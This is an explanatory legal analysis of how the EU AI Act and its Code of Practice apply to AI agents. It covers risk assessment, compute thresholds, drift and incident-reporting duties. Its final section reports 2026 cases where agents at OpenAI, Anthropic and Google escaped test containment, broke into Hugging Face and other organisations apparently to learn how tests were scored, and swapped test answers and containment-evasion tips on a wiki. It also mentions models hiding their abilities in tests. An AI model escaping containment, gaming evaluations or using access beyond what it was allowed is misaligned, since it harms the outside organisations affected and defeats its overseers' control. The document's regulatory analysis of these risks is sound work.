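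Article 15 focuses on technical faults and on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it largely leaves out agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to identify and reduce risks continuously while the system is in use, but it covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which researchers found to be colluding to raise margins. Such harm arises when several companies' software interacts, and a single provider may be unable to prevent it through design.

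### The many-hands problem

Suppose the Dublin firm notices that its agent has begun to rank people with career gaps lower than it did a month ago. The firm can examine its own instructions, the applications and the rankings, but it cannot look inside the Californian developer's model, so it may be unable to tell whether the model caused the change. Yet as the system's provider, the Dublin firm must enable recruiters to interpret the rankings and detect failures.

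Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does but none has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. The Californian developer must give the Dublin firm enough information for a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the Act does not specify how detailed that information must be. A developer might say only that its model performs well on most tasks, with a few general caveats. The complaints channel that the Commission opened in July 2026 should help firms that receive no information, but it is less certain to help those that receive a vague answer.

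Full cooperation would not solve everything either, because the developer does not know the hotel chain's data and only partly understands its own model. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research by Korbak and colleagues showing that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what shaped its behaviour. The companies behind the agent's other tools, such as a calendar service, are not providers of the model or the system, so the Act reaches them mainly through their contracts with the Dublin firm. As a first step, Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already have to supply. That could reveal a fault common to many agents built on one model, though probably too late to help the first firm that runs into it.

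However, the Dublin firm does not always need an explanation. It can give the agent pairs of applications that are identical except for a career gap and compare the rankings. If the rankings differ, the firm has enough reason to withdraw the agent until someone has fixed it, even without knowing why they differ. The many-hands problem is therefore a bigger obstacle to the duty to make the agent's output understandable than to the duty to notice when something has gone wrong.

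### What the draft standards ask for

Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. Most of the drafts were still confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote about the standards, so they inferred from the Act's wording what the standards would have to contain. They expected, for example, that human oversight would need a mix of after-the-fact review, real-time intervention and continuous monitoring.

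The draft standard on human oversight, published in August 2026 by DIN, the German standards body, largely supports them. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has sections on retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other sections cover the time a person has to react, the overloading of overseers, and tests for automation bias. One covers cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time, which suggests that the drafters do not expect a person to be able to stop every action. Another covers limits on the risk that may remain when oversight depends on the deployer. If the final standard keeps that section, it could narrow the gap between Articles 14 and 26, because the Dublin firm could not rely on the hotel chain to manage the most serious risks.

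The draft on logging may matter even more for agents. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability in the context of the Act as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from its automatic logs. The reconstruction must let the provider or an authority verify that the system still matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Providers would also have to log events that might point to a substantial modification. Where harm is irreversible, they would have to keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. For the recruitment agent, this would probably mean recording which applications it read, which tools it used and what its notes contained each time it ranked someone.

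CEN's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves more to the provider. It requires companies to set objective criteria for the risks they accept but does not specify acceptable levels. Two makers of recruitment agents could both follow the standard while tolerating quite different amounts of unfair ranking. However, the draft adopts the Act's broad definition of foreseeable misuse, which includes interaction with other AI systems, so the Dublin firm would have to consider applicants who send their own agents.

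Standards for accuracy and robustness seem to be furthest behind. Their separate projects began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's entries for Parts 4 and 5 of the framework. Providers therefore have the least official detail on the requirement that suits agents worst. In 2025, before the drafts on logging and oversight came out, The Future Society, a think tank, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Those drafts look better suited to agents than it expected.

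### Agents that drift untraceably

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot comply if it drifts in ways that cannot be traced, which would keep it off the EU market. They treat other kinds of change differently, and the table applies their distinctions to the recruitment agent.

| What changes | Consequence according to Nannini and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The agent picks a different tool from a documented list, or looks up the chain's hiring policy | No substantial modification, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour |
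| The agent retrains itself on recruiters' decisions | Possibly a substantial modification, if the original assessment did not cover it |
| The agent's notes build up over months, or it combines tools in new ways, and its rankings shift | If the provider cannot detect and describe the shift, it cannot show that the agent still complies |

The argument behind the last row is that a provider fails several requirements at once if it cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did when assessed. Such a provider cannot show that the stated accuracy still holds, that people are overseeing the agent effectively, or that its logs and its monitoring after sale are adequate.

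Nannini and colleagues overstate this conclusion by calling it the current legal position. The high-risk requirements did not apply when they wrote in April 2026 and still do not, because the Omnibus has since postponed them. The requirements therefore do not yet keep an untraceable recruitment agent off the market. The conclusion is better understood as a forecast of what will happen to such agents if neither the agents nor the rules change.

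They propose treating the agent's changing state as a series of versions. The provider would save the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a threshold. This looks feasible for the recruitment agent. The Dublin firm could run it on the same few hundred test applications every week and restore last month's notes if the results changed too much. It could also wipe the notes after each vacancy, but then the agent would never learn what the recruiters like. Compliance looks harder for more open-ended agents. Nannini and colleagues concede in a footnote that there are no published tools yet for demonstrating compliance when several agents work together.

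This is arguably not a failure of the law. Product safety law places the burden of proof on the maker, and few people would want a lift whose manufacturer could not tell whether the brakes still worked. People rejected by a recruitment agent did not choose to deal with it and cannot inspect it. The requirement still allows agents in hiring and lending, but it pushes companies towards agents with limited memory, fixed tools and frequent tests. Some of the changes that helped Anthropic's shop were similar, such as set procedures and better records.

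But if nobody can obtain the tools to prove that a certain kind of agent complies, the Act bans that kind of agent from high-risk uses, even though lawmakers never openly decided to do so. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector will struggle to find drift that the provider itself cannot trace. A scrupulous company might then stay out of the market while a careless one declares its agent compliant and sells it. These requirements also don't limit drift in a general agent whose provider has properly excluded high-risk uses.

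The law seems to be working as intended when it keeps untraceable agents out of hiring and lending, because a company that wants to sell agents for those uses can build a traceable one. The law is harder to defend where no redesign would make an agent comply. The Dublin firm can limit its agent's memory and hold back its emails, but it cannot produce a meaningful accuracy figure for a judgement with no right answer, or explain a model that another company built and does not fully understand.

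## Duties on the developers of the models that agents run on

A Californian developer trained the model that the Dublin firm's agent runs on. The duties on that developer have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk requirements will apply to the firm's agent. They apply whatever people use the model for, so the developer cannot avoid them by describing its product as an office assistant. This matters most for capable general agents, which may never count as high-risk. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission named AI agents among the products that companies build on such models.

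### What every model provider owes

The Act defines GPAI models by their generality and sets no minimum size. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat at least 10^23 training operations as one rough sign that a model qualifies, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

Article 53, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, sets out the duties of all providers. Each provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested its model and what its evaluations found, which authorities can ask to see. It must give a separate set of documents to companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy that respects rights holders who have opted out of data mining, and publish a summary of the training content using a template from the AI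 Office.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. In return, they must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use. A firm that builds an agent on a small open model can therefore examine the model, but it has no right to the documents that a commercial developer would have to give it.

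### When a model has systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

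Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the legal definition of systemic risk, which has three conditions. The risk must stem from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, on people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or on society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. A model that lets an agent break into well-defended company networks without help probably poses a systemic risk. A refund agent that pays the wrong customer does not, because much weaker models make the same mistake.

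Because the definition compares each model with the best of its time, the models it covers change as the technology advances. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents this as part of the design. Carey (2025) is more critical, arguing in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law rather than resolving it.

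### The compute threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the 2026 amendments, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The Omnibus did not change this threshold.

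Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Above 10^25? |
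|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes, barely |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The model in the first row is well above the Commission's guide figure for a GPAI model, so its developer has the duties in Article 53 but probably not those in Article 55. A developer can cross the threshold for the Article 55 duties without making the model larger, as the second row shows. The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative computation, so later rounds of training should count as well.

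A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data in advance, so it usually knows before training whether it will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

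The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training computation, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria also include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, so designation suits agents better than the threshold does. After six months, a designated model's provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons.

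### What training compute misses

Part of what an agent can do comes from tools and software that developers add after training, and these additions don't change the figure in the table. A model with a browser and a terminal can test a website for weaknesses, read the error messages and try something else, whereas without tools it can only describe how to run the test. The surrounding software can also split a long task into steps, store notes between them and have several copies of the model work at once.

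Computation at run time has a similar effect. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 5% of its attempts, and the agent can check each attempt by running it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Real attempts tend to fail for similar reasons, so the gain is usually smaller, but an agent that tries repeatedly can still do much that the same model rarely manages on its first try. A model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations could therefore become more dangerous than a larger model that answers only once.

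The Code of Practice requires signatories to update their risk assessment if a model gains access to more tools or more run-time computation in a way that materially changes what it can do. But this duty applies only to models already classed as having systemic risk, and the threshold that brings most models into that class doesn't account for tools or run-time computation.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried instead about how many models the threshold would cover. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but their statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast way to contest the presumption, and explore measures not based on computation.

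### The case for keeping the threshold

The threshold's main advantage is that a developer can calculate a model's training computation before training begins, while test results come only once there is a model to test. Training computation is also harder to disguise than ability, because a model may perform worse in a test than it could, and a developer has some reason not to test thoroughly. Tools help most when the model is already good at using them, so training computation still gives some indication of how capable an agent could become.

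Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks of what models can do. The Commission can do both without a new law. Raising the threshold would address the chairs' concern about too many models, but it would let more small models with powerful tools go unnoticed, so it would make sense only if the Commission also used its power to designate models below the threshold.

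The Commission can use that power only if it finds out that a small model has become dangerous. In July 2025 the chairs complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching the frontier of AI development, and the 60-member scientific panel first met only in mid-2026. Designation also puts duties only on the model's developer. If the Dublin firm built a powerful hacking agent around someone else's small model, the Commission could designate the model, but the firm would have no duties under Article 55, even though it had made the model dangerous.

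On balance, the threshold is useful as an early warning, and an equally simple replacement would be hard to find. It is a poor measure of what an agent can do, but the Act does not require the Commission to treat it as one.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and the Code supplies most of the detail. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Article 55 uses the phrase "presumption of conformity" only for harmonised standards, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to the Code as well. The difference may matter little in practice, because the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply.

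The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires lighter tests during development, a full assessment before a model reaches the market, and monitoring afterwards.

**Risks to assess.** Every signatory must assess four risks:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
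- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups of people or of important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists capabilities and tendencies that may cause them. Many of these concern agents directly, such as working autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools, evading oversight and colluding with other AI systems. The provider then writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. For loss of control, the Californian developer might consider a coding agent inside the company that copies its own model to an outside server.

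The Code requires testers to match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent tools and surrounding software, because only asking the model questions would miss much of the danger. Expected use includes the uses that the provider plans and, within limits, known uses of similar models. If customers already run similar models as coding agents with terminal access, the provider should normally test its new model with a terminal too. Testers must also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests.

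The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with these demands. Its examples include cyber tests with flexible limits on how much a model may generate, and tests on chemical and biological weapons that gave the model five attempts at a question. Five attempts would raise the 5% success rate in the earlier example to about 23%, so such a test could still greatly understate what an agent achieves in 50 attempts.

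**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.** For each of the four risks, the provider defines measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The provider must explain how it uses these levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for gaps in testing, safeguards that people get around, and improvements to the model after the assessment. For example, a developer that considers cyber risk unacceptable once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks might act at 35%, because better tools could soon raise the score.

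If the risk is unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that it soon will be, the provider must take measures and assess the model again before proceeding. Where necessary, it must keep the model off the market, restrict access to it or withdraw it.

**Safeguards and security.** The provider chooses safeguards suited to the model, and they must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The Code's examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. Providers must at least consider attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also guard against insiders, including staff and the company's own AI models. The security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because there would be little to gain from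 stealing it.

**Outside evaluators.** Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, with enough time, information and access to do so properly. The provider can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must account for the added uncertainty. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is no riskier than an assessed one. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

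**Reports to the AI Office.** Signatories must send the AI Office two main documents, a framework and a model report. The framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, including the risk levels it uses and when it expects to reach the next one. The model report explains why a particular model is safe enough to release and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also includes test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories normally submit the model report by the time the model goes on the market, but a provider acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

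A provider must renew the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the report's original reasoning, for example by giving the model powerful new tools, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. This may be the most useful rule in the Code for agents, because companies often add tools and run-time computation to models already on sale.

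### What the provider decides for itself

The Code does not specify how much risk is too much. The provider sets the risk levels and the safety margin, chooses the outside evaluators and decides whether to release the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework for developers. One of its examples of an unacceptable risk level is a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The Code does not prescribe this wording, and developers can change it. One company could set the limit at attacks on small, poorly defended firms, and another at attacks on hardened networks.

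There is a good argument for this freedom, because a fixed limit written in 2025 would probably have suited neither the models nor the tests of late 2026. The Code instead requires state-of-the-art methods, which it defines as going beyond what providers already accept as best practice, so the standard for testing should rise as the science improves. But better tests do not determine how much risk a company may accept, and a company in a close race with its competitors is badly placed to decide that alone.

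The AI Office also has to rely heavily on what providers tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. The random samples and the outside evaluators already provide some check, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and test it itself.

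### Little about controlling agents

The Code covers agents much more thoroughly in assessing risk than in controlling it. Its list of safeguards mentions agents once, in an example about "safe ecosystems of AI agents", which could include ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Its security measures add isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. The Code does not expressly require providers to limit an agent's permissions, have a person approve irreversible actions, or ensure that someone can stop an agent mid-task.

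One reason is that the chapter covers models, not systems. Such controls are usually part of the software around the model, which often belongs to another company. The Californian developer can test its model with a mailbox attached, but it cannot know that the Dublin firm will let the agent send 180 rejections without approval.

A developer may still have to impose such controls. If its tests show that cyber risk is acceptable only when the model runs without internet access, it must restrict access accordingly or keep the model off the market. But that obligation depends on the developer's own assessment and covers only systemic risks. Many ordinary agent failures, such as deleting a client's files, are not systemic risks. The high-risk rules would require controls against some of these failures, but they do not cover coding agents. So even if a developer assesses its model carefully under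 the Code, a firm that builds a coding agent on that model has no duty under the Act to limit what the agent can delete.

Guidance could fill part of this gap. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour while running. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing agents as a possible topic for future work.

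### Who has signed

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission, 2026), most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are applying it.

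Meta refused to sign the GPAI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta later signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission (2026). No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, appeared on the list of signatories to the GPAI Code.

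Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties if they place a model on the EU market. They must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance, which gives them more freedom but less certainty. The absence of Chinese developers from the signatories matters especially for agents, because several of them release models anyone can download. Once a company in Europe runs such a model on its own computers, the developer can no longer filter its outputs or withdraw it, so many of the Code's safeguards would have to be applied before release.

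The Code has not changed since it was published on 10 July 2025. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Office produces a new text, it will invite the signatories to sign again, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time. A stricter version could therefore lose some of the companies that signed the first one, although they would still have to comply with Article 55.

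In 2026, the Commission and the signatories worked on interpreting the existing text. Their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed the safety and copyright chapters at its fourth meeting on 17 July, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets in detail the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a checklist for assigning responsibilities such as managing risks and checking that the company's safety measures are adequate. Such guidance can clarify the existing commitments, but a new duty to control agents would require changing the Code or the Act.

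## Incidents in testing: unreleased models and the duty to report

One of the four duties in Article 55 is to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In 2026, agents at three leading developers left their test environments and reached other organisations' computer systems. Lawmakers had done little to plan for such events. Whether a developer has to report one depends on whether the Act covers unreleased models and whether the event did enough harm to count as a serious incident.

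### What happened

In the earliest case, in May, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and used RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download shared software. Outside security researchers revealed this in September and wrote that the agents had also tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

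In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity test. METR investigated the case in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that they spent roughly four days inside Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The known damage is limited. The agents reached a small set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international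 incident monitor, records no theft of customer data.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations the same summer. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had treated those systems as part of the exercise, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

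Another OpenAI case matters for the reporting rules, although it involved no break-in. In the spring, thousands of agents took over DSEwiki, an openly editable German website about programming, and posted some 18,000 messages there. They swapped answers to test questions and tips for evading containment, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Outside researchers published the story on 4 September.

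### Whether the Act applies before release

Lawyers who doubt that the Act covers these cases argue from its origins in product safety law and from the fact that most of its duties begin when a system or model is placed on the market. The Act defines this as first supplying the system or model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an essay by Zhang Ying, combines that definition with two others. One excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the category of GPAI models, and the other defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. On this reading, a model that nobody outside the company can obtain has no provider in the legal sense, so nobody owes the duties in Article 55.

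The exemptions for scientific research, in Article 2(6), and for testing before release, in Article 2(8), support the same conclusion. Article 2(8) is more useful to a commercial developer, because a company that hopes to sell what it learns can hardly claim a purely scientific purpose. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters relies on Article 2(8) to conclude that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting rules.

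The European Commission disagrees, at least in general terms. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Several provisions support this view, because they would make little sense if duties began only at release. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can arise long before the model goes on sale. Under Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident.

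If a developer starts training a model in January and sells it in June, it is reasonable to hold the developer responsible for the risks it ran in March. The Commission's statement covers that case well, but it applies less clearly to a model shelved in May, because no sale ever makes the company a provider. The lifecycle argument establishes how long the duties last for a model that the Act covers, while the sceptics dispute whether the Act covers an unreleased model at all. They will find the notification duty in Article 52 hardest to explain, since a developer may have to notify the Commission before deciding whether to release the model.

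### A model used only inside its developer

On the product-law reading, if the Californian developer finishes a new model and keeps it for its own staff, the duties do not apply because it has not supplied the model to anyone. However, the Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic might amount to placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

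Recital 97 gives the Commission's position some support. It excludes a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties may apply to other internal uses. The recital therefore supports the company's position if its engineers run the model in a closed test, but the Commission's if they use it to operate a paid service for European customers, even though no customer has access to the model. But a recital can only help to interpret the Act's articles and cannot add duties to them.

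In Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official took a narrower position than the lifecycle statement suggests: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

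The Act's wording gives this theory little support. Supplying a model in the course of business is deliberate, and losing control of an agent is nearly the opposite. Barry Scannell, the William Fry lawyer who warned about companies becoming high-risk providers by accident, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had gone into service. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, though a test that a developer deliberately connects to the live internet fits it better.

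The Commission has a better argument based on the exemption's purpose. Lawmakers could exempt testing because a model in a closed environment affects nobody outside it, and that reason no longer applies once an agent is operating on someone else's servers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" in such cases. But this argument applies only after an agent has escaped, so it gives the AI Office no clear basis for inspecting the containment beforehand, when an inspection could still prevent damage.

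Product liability law has faced a similar question. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares. For AI, Gori asks whether a company need only say it did not want the outcome, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent it. The text of the testing exemption in Article 2(8) does not currently distinguish between careful and careless developers, but if courts took the second approach, only developers with careful containment could rely on the exemption.

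The table shows how the two readings apply to the Californian developer's model.

| Situation | Product-law reading | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs only in closed tests | Exempt | No enforcement during testing |
| Staff use it to run a service sold in the EU | Probably exempt, though Recital 97 weakens the argument | May count as placing on the market |
| It escapes from a test and affects companies in the EU | Still exempt, because nobody supplied it | The Act becomes enforceable |
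| It is already on sale in the EU, and staff run it in a test | Covered, because the exemption ends at release | Covered |

The last row may matter most for the Hugging Face case. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe, and that its provider must secure it and report serious incidents. If OpenAI had released it before the test, Article 2(8) did not exempt testing it. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. But both models took part, so OpenAI could use the exemption for only one of them.

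The internal model may not even be legally separate from the models OpenAI sells. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI built the internal model from the same run as a model it sells, the Commission could treat the two as one model already on the market. This would bring many experimental versions under the Act without relying on a theory about escapes. It would not cover models from new training runs, which are likely to include a developer's most capable unreleased models.

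On the wording alone, the sceptics have the stronger argument about a new model in a closed test, and probably also about one that escapes, while the Commission has the stronger argument about a model that is on sale or supports something on sale. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need an update if the exemption covers escaped models. He also said that judging each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty".

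### What counts as a serious incident

Even if the Act covers the model, its provider has to report only serious incidents. The definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
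- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The words "leads to" make harm a condition. "Indirectly" allows a longer chain of causes, but the chain must still end in one of the listed harms. Suppose an agent copies a hospital's passwords during a test. If criminals later find the passwords in the agent's notes and use them to close the emergency ward, the agent has indirectly led to serious harm. If the hospital changes the passwords before anyone uses them, the incident probably doesn't meet the definition, even though the agent did the same thing.

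DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the Act for leaving many of these terms undefined or vague. The European Commission published draft guidance on the definition in September 2025, but the guidance does not formally cover models. It was written for Article 73, which places a similar reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems. Both duties use the same term, though, and the AI Office could hardly give it an unrelated meaning for models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains the draft's interpretation of "serious" and "irreversible" disruption, under which modest, repairable damage would probably not qualify.

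The definition requires a report only after someone has been hurt, which fits poorly with the purpose of reporting. The first aim in the European Commission's (2025) draft is to let authorities identify harmful patterns and important risks early, and an early warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

### Why a break-in may fall below the line

The Hugging Face attack was serious in the ordinary sense, since hundreds of agents worked together to get into another company's systems, but its consequences are harder to match to the list. Nobody was physically hurt. A platform for sharing models is important to programmers but probably does not count as critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible, because Hugging Face contained the attack. If the internal datasets included personal data, the attack may have involved a breach of data protection law, which would come under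 fundamental rights. Otherwise, the best argument is that the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing the systems again amounts to serious harm to property. The Act sets no minimum for that cost.

The Code of Practice strengthens the case for reporting. Its deadlines depend on the type of harm, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by act legal, a network of law firms.

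| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting periods begin when the provider learns that its model was involved. For incidents involving critical infrastructure or deaths, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The first report must describe the harm and who suffered it, the events that led to it, the model involved and the provider's response. The provider then sends updates every four weeks. The analysis of the causes is due in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, so the provider can file the first report before it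 understands what went wrong.

The row on cybersecurity has no counterpart in Article 3(49), which does not mention break-ins. For a signatory such as OpenAI, the five-day deadline seems clearly to apply to the Hugging Face attack. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that the Act lists only four kinds of harm and that its agents caused none of them. Even a signatory might argue that the Code only sets deadlines for incidents that already meet the Act's definition, because a voluntary document cannot extend the law. Whether a company has to report a break-in may therefore depend on whether it signed the Code.

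In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch find that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. Küsters considers the case exempt. The facts above suggest that Bastians and Herbosch's finding is more plausible, since a model that was apparently on sale took part and the target was a company with customers in the EU. Their argument would be much weaker without those two facts. If a new model that its developer never releases entered a small American firm's network and copied a few files, the AI Office might have no right to be told.

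The break-ins by models in testing at Anthropic and Google raise the same difficulty. Unauthorised access to three organisations and entry into three companies' systems are not on the Act's list of reportable harms, so the duty to report depends on what the models did after they got in. The number of victims matters only if the harm to each can be added together.

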